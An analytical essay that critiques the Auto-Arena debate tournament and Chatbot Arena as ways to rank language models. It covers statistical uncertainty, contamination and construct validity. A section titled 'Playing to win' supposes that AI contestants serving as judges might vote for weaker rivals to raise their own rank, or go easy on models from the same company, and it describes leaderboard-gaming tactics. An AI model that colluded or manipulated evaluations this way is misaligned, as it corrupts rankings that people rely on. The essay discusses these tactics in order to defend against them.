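| Full design | 9 | 0.9167 | 10 |
| No discussion among judges | 9 | 0.8833 | 14 |
| No debates | 9 | 0.8667 | 16 |
| Full design, more models | 15 | 0.9214 | 44 |
| Full design, in Chinese | 7 | 0.9286 | 4 |

The last column follows from the formula for ρ, which for nine models simplifies to 1 − D/120, where D is the sum of squared differences between the models' ranks in the tournament and in the human vote. When two neighbours in the tournament's ranking trade places, D changes by twice the gap between their ranks in the human vote. Removing the debates raised D by 6, which could result from a single swap if voters had placed the two models three ranks apart. Removing the discussion raised D by 4, which could also result from a single swap, of models two ranks apart in the vote.

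Swaps like these easily happen by chance. With Swiss pairing and 40 debates per pairing, the gap between two models' ratings has a margin of error of about 78 points, and Zhao and colleagues report only one tournament for each version. Both results are in the direction we would expect if debates and discussion help, but they are weak evidence that either does.

The version without debates also uses far fewer tokens, because a judge who reads only the two opening answers reads perhaps 1,100 tokens instead of 5,224. An organiser could therefore ask far more than 40 questions with the token budget for 40 debates, and the debates might not outperform that larger set of questions.

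The headline figure is uncertain too. If the nine models were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval for ρ would run from about 0.65 to 0.98, and for the fifteen models from about 0.77 to 0.97. In fact, the nine came from eight families, and most were the newest or strongest of their family, so many pairs, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, differed widely in ability and were easy to rank. People who consult a ranking usually want to choose between models that are close in ability.

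### The benchmarks it beat

Zhao and colleagues also report that Auto-Arena agrees with human votes better than six existing benchmarks do.

| Method | ρ, nine-model comparison | ρ, fifteen-model comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Arena | 0.9167 | 0.9214 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.8571 | 0.4536 |
| MT-Bench | 0.8286 | 0.8873 |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.8214 | 0.7632 |
| MMLU | 0.5636 | 0.4620 |
| GPQA | 0.3684 | 0.6286 |
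| OpenLLM Leaderboard | −0.1539 | 0.3250 |

These figures can't all describe the same nine models. For nine untied models, MT-Bench's 0.8286 would need D to be 20.57, but D is always a whole number. It fits six models, with D = 6. AlpacaEval's figure fits seven models, and Arena-Hard's fits seven or eight. Ties could produce odd values as well, but the likeliest explanation is that some models had no published score on some benchmarks. (One caption in the paper puts the main experiment at seven models, though Auto-Arena's own correlations fit nine.)

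With six models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking changes ρ by 0.057. MT-Bench's ρ is 0.088 lower than Auto-Arena's, which is equivalent to one or two such swaps, on a different set of models. This difference is too small to show that Auto-Arena is better.

Adding six models nearly halved Arena-Hard's correlation with Chatbot Arena, the strangest result in the table. Arena-Hard consists of difficult requests from Chatbot Arena's users, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, so the two rankings ought to agree fairly well. With fifteen untied models, a correlation of 0.4536 means the squared rank differences add up to 306, so a typical model is four or five places from its rank in the human vote, compared with fewer than two for Auto-Arena. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the fall. Some scores may have been missing or come from different versions of the models.

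Whatever the cause, the table shows that a benchmark's correlation depends on which models are included. Over the same change, the correlation for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 0.37 to 0.63, and Auto-Arena's lead over the next-best method shrank from 6 points to 3.4. A proper comparison would score every method on the same models, then repeat the analysis with each model left out in turn.

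### How good is the yardstick?

A tournament's agreement with Chatbot Arena is meaningful only if Chatbot Arena's ranking is sound. In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* made the most detailed case that it wasn't. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models on the site, and they began investigating after noticing that the site showed voters one of their models unusually rarely.

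"The Leaderboard Illusion", a study of Chatbot Arena, found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30%. It also found that 205 of 243 public models had disappeared from the contests, mostly without announcement. It recommended publishing every score, capping the number of private versions and retiring all models by the same rule.

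LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It put open models at 40.9% of the site's activity. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds around 11 points to a rating, and that this advantage fades as new votes arrive. It also promised to mark retired models and to label the scores of some heavily pre-tested models provisional until they had received 2,000 new votes.

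The critics answered that versions of a model often differ in capability, The Decoder reported. This seems right, but it changes the complaint. If one version is better, choosing it isn't a statistical trick, and users benefit as long as the company releases it. The serious problem arises when the version that wins votes isn't the one people get, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that nothing guaranteed the two would be the same.

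Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned a version of it for the leaderboard, and that version answered a request for the time with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It sells human-written data and evaluations, so it has an interest in showing that public votes are bad. Chiang and colleagues found much less disagreement, with voters and fact-checking experts agreeing 73% to 83% of the time.

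Criticism in 2026 has focused on what a single ranking hides. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models and found that nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes cancel out, because a vote for A over B is matched by one for B over A. That many votes can cancel even when one model is clearly better. If A wins 67 of 100 votes against B, B's 33 votes cancel 33 of A's, so 66% of the votes cancel.

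Their point about close ratings is stronger. In May 2026, only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on the site. They put the leader's chance of winning a vote against the fiftieth at 53%. The usual formula gives 57%, which is still a small advantage.

The rankings also differed widely between languages. The five best models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average when the ranking used votes from a single language family, and Grok 4 came last of the 52 in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Amharic. Some language groups contained only about 50 votes, fewer than one per model, so part of this variation is noise. But rankings from random groups of votes differed less, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation.

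Even a fair count of votes measures what people prefer, which isn't always what is true. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 French votes, makes this distinction before examining how formatting, length and language relate to winning. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that votes reward answers that seem helpful but do little to ensure that those answers are correct, honest or safe. Voters are also self-selected. Fradkin and colleagues note that the data reflect people's decisions to use the site and to vote.

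Arena now tests one such weakness separately with BullshitBench, which gives models questions based on nonsense and counts how often they object. Across more than 80 models, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. This matters for debates because a contestant may have to answer an opponent's faulty question.

Agreement with Chatbot Arena can show that a tournament predicts which models the site's voters will like. This is useful for new or private models that have no votes yet. But agreement can't show that the tournament measures accuracy, because model judges and human voters may both prefer confident, neatly formatted answers. A perfect test of accuracy would disagree with the voters wherever they had rewarded a polished mistake, so a higher correlation with Arena rankings isn't necessarily an improvement.

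A better approach is to compare the ratings with several benchmarks, as Henniger and Poesia did with five public ones for The Token Games. Its ratings correlated at 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), 0.72 with SWE-Bench Pro (programming), 0.77 with both GPQA Diamond and a set of text adventure games, and 0.84 with ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). All five correlations stayed statistically significant whichever single model the researchers left out. These results are more convincing than a single higher correlation would be, because the five benchmarks are unlikely to share the same faults.

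### What fresh questions don't rule out

Zhao and colleagues searched the web for the examiner's questions and for those from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They checked each question against the top ten result snippets from Bing. They counted an exact match if any of three random 50-character stretches of the question appeared in a snippet. A looser test flagged a question if its meaning was more than 80% similar to a snippet's.

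| Questions | Exact match | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Arena's examiner | 2% | 28% |
| MMLU | 42% | 41% |
| ARC-Challenge | 33% | 35% |
| HellaSwag | 18% | 43% |

The examiner clearly wasn't copying questions word for word. The looser test is less reassuring, because the gap between 28% and ARC-Challenge's 35% could easily be chance. With 100 questions from each source, the difference between two of these percentages has a standard error of about 7 points.

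A newly written question can also pose a familiar problem. In one of its maths questions, the examiner asks for the solution of dy/dx + 2y = e^(−2x), given that y(0) = 1. The answer is (x + 1)e^(−2x), and any model trained on a few calculus textbooks has seen dozens of equations that can be solved with the same steps. Applying a familiar method is a real skill, and much of what people want from a chatbot, but a debate that opens with such a question doesn't show that a model could handle a problem for which it had no method.

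A web search also can't check private training data, which may include exam-style questions that developers bought or generated with a strong model, possibly the same model that later serves as examiner. Zhao and colleagues published some of their questions and put sample debates online, so a later tournament needs a new set.

Follow-up questions should reduce the value of a memorised answer. The best evidence comes from Cao and Zhao, who trained a small model on exam questions and saw its exam score rise by 32 points without any clear gain in debates, but those debates assigned each model a side. Someone could cheaply run the same experiment on Auto-Arena by training a small open model on the seed questions and good answers to them, then entering it alongside an untouched copy. If the trained copy gets a higher rating, the debates don't protect against contamination as well as their designers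 hope.

### Do the examiner's questions stand in for real ones?

Zhao and colleagues showed two volunteers 30 maths questions from the examiner and 30 "real-life" ones, in random order. For each one, the volunteers could answer that a model had written it, that it was real, or that they couldn't tell.

| | Volunteer 1 | Volunteer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27.1% | 38.9% |
| Incorrect | 27.1% | 11.9% |
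| Couldn't tell | 45.8% | 49.2% |

The second of the paper's two volunteers could apparently tell the two kinds of question apart about half the time, although the paper concludes that people most likely can't. The paper's percentages fit a total of 59 questions, of which this volunteer got 23 right and 7 wrong. That is 77% correct when the volunteer was willing to guess, and someone flipping a coin would do as well only about once in 400 tries. The first volunteer did no better than chance, with 16 right and 16 wrong.

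The kappa between the volunteers was −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the judgments were subjective. It may be, but it could equally mean that one volunteer noticed something the other missed.

A bigger problem is that none of the real questions came from people using a chatbot. Sixteen came from college entrance exams, four from a school maths competition and ten from MT-Bench, which experts wrote. At best, the study shows that the examiner can write questions like those in an exam.

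The second study had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku debate both sets of questions. GPT-4 Turbo won 80.0% of the debates on the examiner's questions and 75.9% on the others. With about 30 debates in each set, the 4-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly −17 to +25. As in the test of self-bias, the two models were so unequal that GPT-4 Turbo would probably have won on almost any questions, so the study can't show that evenly matched models would finish in the same order on both sets. It also covers only maths, where exam questions and everyday requests may differ least.

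The mix of questions is artificial too, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Each of the eight categories gets five questions per pairing, so roleplay counts as much as coding. The examiner also has to write questions that a chatbot can answer "without additional inputs", which excludes requests that involve a user's own long document or need a web search.

A convincing test would run the whole tournament twice, once with the examiner's questions and once with real requests, and compare the rankings. Chatbot Arena has published two sets of votes with their prompts, one of about 100,000 votes and one of about 140,000. Many models will have trained on them, so recent, unpublished requests would be better if the organiser can get them. Otherwise, rewriting the published ones would help a little.

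### Should attacking an opponent count?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. A model's rating in a debate tournament depends partly on how well the model finds faults in other models' work and asks them awkward questions. The hardest question about these tournaments is whether a score for general ability should include those skills, and statistics alone can't settle it.

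The case for including attacking skill is fairly strong. A model needs to understand a subject to see where another model has gone wrong, and it can't prepare for a particular opponent's mistake by memorising a test. Attacking also still separates models when answering no longer does. In The Token Games, GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of its opponents' valid puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 97.6%, but as proposers they won 60% and 38% of their rounds.

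New contestants also make the contest harder, which can't happen with a fixed exam. In *MathDuels*, the maths tournament between 19 models, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked at problems by the two strongest newcomers. Of these, 27.6% were too hard for at least one of the three previous leaders, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. (The paper reports 275 problems by the newcomers, but at 30 per model there should be at most 60, so the sample size is unclear.)

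A combined score mixes abilities that people may want to know about separately. Henniger and Poesia found that success at solving puzzles had a correlation of 0.80 with SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 0.57 for success at proposing them. With ARC-AGI the order was reversed, at 0.80 for solving and 0.90 for proposing. Someone choosing a programming assistant would learn more from the solving score than from the combined one.

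Debates might also reward models for being argumentative. Auto-Arena requires contestants to criticise every answer, including good ones, and a model that excels at this could be tiresome to work with. Zhao and colleagues don't test whether the winners are more argumentative with ordinary users. It is also unclear how much the criticism affects the judges' decisions, because their instructions don't mention it.

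The most worrying evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran Auto-Arena's public design on the ten models in LivingArena, adding an eleventh so that enough judges were eligible. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.018). Claude Opus 4.7 came first in Auto-Arena and seventh in LivingArena, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came ninth in Auto-Arena and second in LivingArena.

The correlation between the rankings was 0.552 on debates where the judges had a reference answer and −0.236 on the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute this to what each contest measures, because LivingArena records whether questions are valid and answers correct, while Auto-Arena's judges pick the winner of a whole debate. That is plausible, but ten models are too few to be sure. The 95% interval around the correlation of −0.018 runs from about −0.6 to +0.6, and the difference between the two subsets could also be chance.

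The comparison doesn't show which ranking is better, and the designers of one of the two contests made it. But both methods have models question one another and are supposed to show which model is more capable, so even a true correlation of 0.6 would be low. Auto-Arena's close agreement with human votes was measured only on models from 2023 and 2024, which differed much more in ability, so it may not hold for today's leading models.

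The safest course for a general-purpose ranking is to follow SKATE, which lets contestants write the questions but scores only their answers. A ranking of models for work such as reviewing code or checking proofs should credit skill at attacking, because that work requires finding faults.

### A rating depends on who else enters

Unlike an exam score, a model's tournament rating depends on who else takes part, so adding or removing a third model can change which of two others ranks higher. Suppose each pair of models holds 100 debates, and B beats A in 55, A beats C in 70, and B beats C in 65.

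| Contestants | A's wins | B's wins | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 45 + 70 = 115 | 55 + 65 = 120 | B |
| A, B and three copies of C | 45 + 210 = 255 | 55 + 195 = 250 | A |

A overtakes B although neither model has changed and B still wins most of their debates. In practice, the copies could be three similar models from one company.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured how far duplicating a rival can raise a model's rank, using a public set of more than 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for the rival whose duplication would help it most, then added ten copies of that rival with the same results. Most models that benefited rose by one to seven places, but one rose from nineteenth to fourth. The weakness comes from the Bradley-Terry rating method, so a debate tournament that uses it has the same weakness.

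Debates give the other entrants more influence over a model's ranking than votes do. In Chatbot Arena, which uses votes, the other entrants affect only how a model's results translate into a rating. In Auto-Arena, they also write two of the three questions each contestant answers in a debate, and the highest-ranked of them serve as judges. A newcomer that reaches the top five can therefore change the results of debates it doesn't compete in.

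An organiser can limit the problem by admitting only one model per family, or by giving each family the same total weight however many of its models compete. Publishing the list of contestants beside every rating also helps, because a rating of 1200 in one pool is not comparable to a rating of 1200 in another.

### Playing to win

Once a ranking affects sales, companies will try to do well in it, most simply by training for its format. In an experiment reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a model, and so isn't representative of human votes. That is a fair defence of Chatbot Arena, but it counts against Auto-Arena, which also relies on model judges.

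A company could also train its model on practice debates, using the published prompts and any judge it likes. Some of this training would improve the model's reasoning, but some would only teach it what the judges like, such as opening every criticism with a firm verdict. Changing the judges and the wording of the prompts between tournaments makes learning those preferences less useful.

Entering many versions of a model and keeping the best result inflates its rating more in a small tournament, because ratings based on fewer debates are noisier. LMArena estimates an advantage of around 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. After only 160 debates, the best of 50 identical entries would finish about 60 points above its true level on average. New votes gradually correct this error on Chatbot Arena, but a finished tournament collects no new debates. The organiser should therefore have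 the winner debate again on new questions and rate it only on those results.

A model that is both contestant and judge could raise its own rank by voting for the weaker of two rivals. Auto-Arena stops a model from judging its own debates, but the model may still judge debates between its rivals. Fleisig and colleagues simulated voters who promote a particular model by voting for it whenever it appears, and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. Adding at most 10,000 of these votes, about a tenth of the data, lifted some models by 15 places. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

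A contestant serving as a judge could apply the second half of that rule by voting for the weaker of two rivals. The simulation doesn't show that any model would do this, and each judge has only one vote in five, but using judges from outside the tournament removes the possibility.

Models might also go easy on opponents from the same company. The Token Games offers some evidence against this, since models solved puzzles written by their own company's models no more often than other puzzles. A debate leaves more room for leniency, because a contestant can choose to overlook an error. Auto-Arena tells contestants only that they face "another chatbot assistant", but a model may recognise its opponent's style. Fleisig and colleagues wrote software that identified open-weight models from their answers with more than 80% precision, and models available only through their developers' servers more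 than 40% to 50% of the time. Contestants may not be able to do the same during a debate.

To test for leniency, the organiser can give a model a set of flawed answers, half written by a relative and half by an unrelated model, with errors of similar difficulty. If the model misses clearly more of its relative's errors, it is either being lenient or failing to spot the same kinds of error as its relative. Both are reasons not to count debates between relatives. To tell the two apart, the organiser can have a third model reword the answers and see whether the gap disappears, which would suggest leniency.

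### Tests worth running

The first test is to remove one action at a time while keeping the contestants, seed questions and judges the same. To remove criticisms, the organiser can delete them from finished transcripts and ask the judges to vote again, which requires no new debates and shows whether criticism sways the judges. Alternatively, the organiser can rerun the debates without the criticise action, which also shows whether criticism changes how contestants answer later questions.

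To test the raise action, the organiser can replace the contestants' follow-ups with questions from an outside model that has read the same answers. If the ranking stays the same, the contestants' questions add little beyond what any competent questioner would ask. The last version keeps only the opening answers and spends the money saved on more opening questions.

These comparisons need a baseline, so the organiser should first run the full tournament twice with different seed questions and compare the two rankings. If the second run changes D by 6, then a change of 6 after removing the debates is no evidence that debates matter.

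If every model has debated every other, the organiser can test whether the ranking depends on the pool without running new debates. The organiser drops each model in turn, then each model family, and refits the ratings each time. Any two models that change order should share a place in the published ranking.

The same exercise shows how much a correlation with human votes depends on individual models. If Auto-Arena's D of 10 comes from one swap of models two places apart and one swap of neighbours, leaving out one model would give a ρ between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on which model is left out. That range is wider than the difference between the versions with and without debates.

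Finally, the organiser should publish three scores instead of one:

| Score | How to measure it | Outside evidence to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Share of valid questions answered correctly, or judges' votes on the answers alone where no answer key exists | New questions by people, with checked answers, and blind human votes |
| Criticising | Errors found in a fixed set of answers, minus false complaints about flawless ones | Experts' reviews of the same answers |
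| Asking | Share of all questions asked that are valid and that the opponent gets wrong | How often outside models fail the same questions |

The criticism test has to include the flawless answers, because otherwise a model that objects to everything would get credit for finding every error. The question-asking score counts invalid questions as failures for a similar reason. For each score, the organiser should choose the outside evidence to compare it with before seeing the results. Otherwise, with six benchmarks to choose from and correlations that vary as much as Arena-Hard's did, almost any ranking will agree well with at least one of them.
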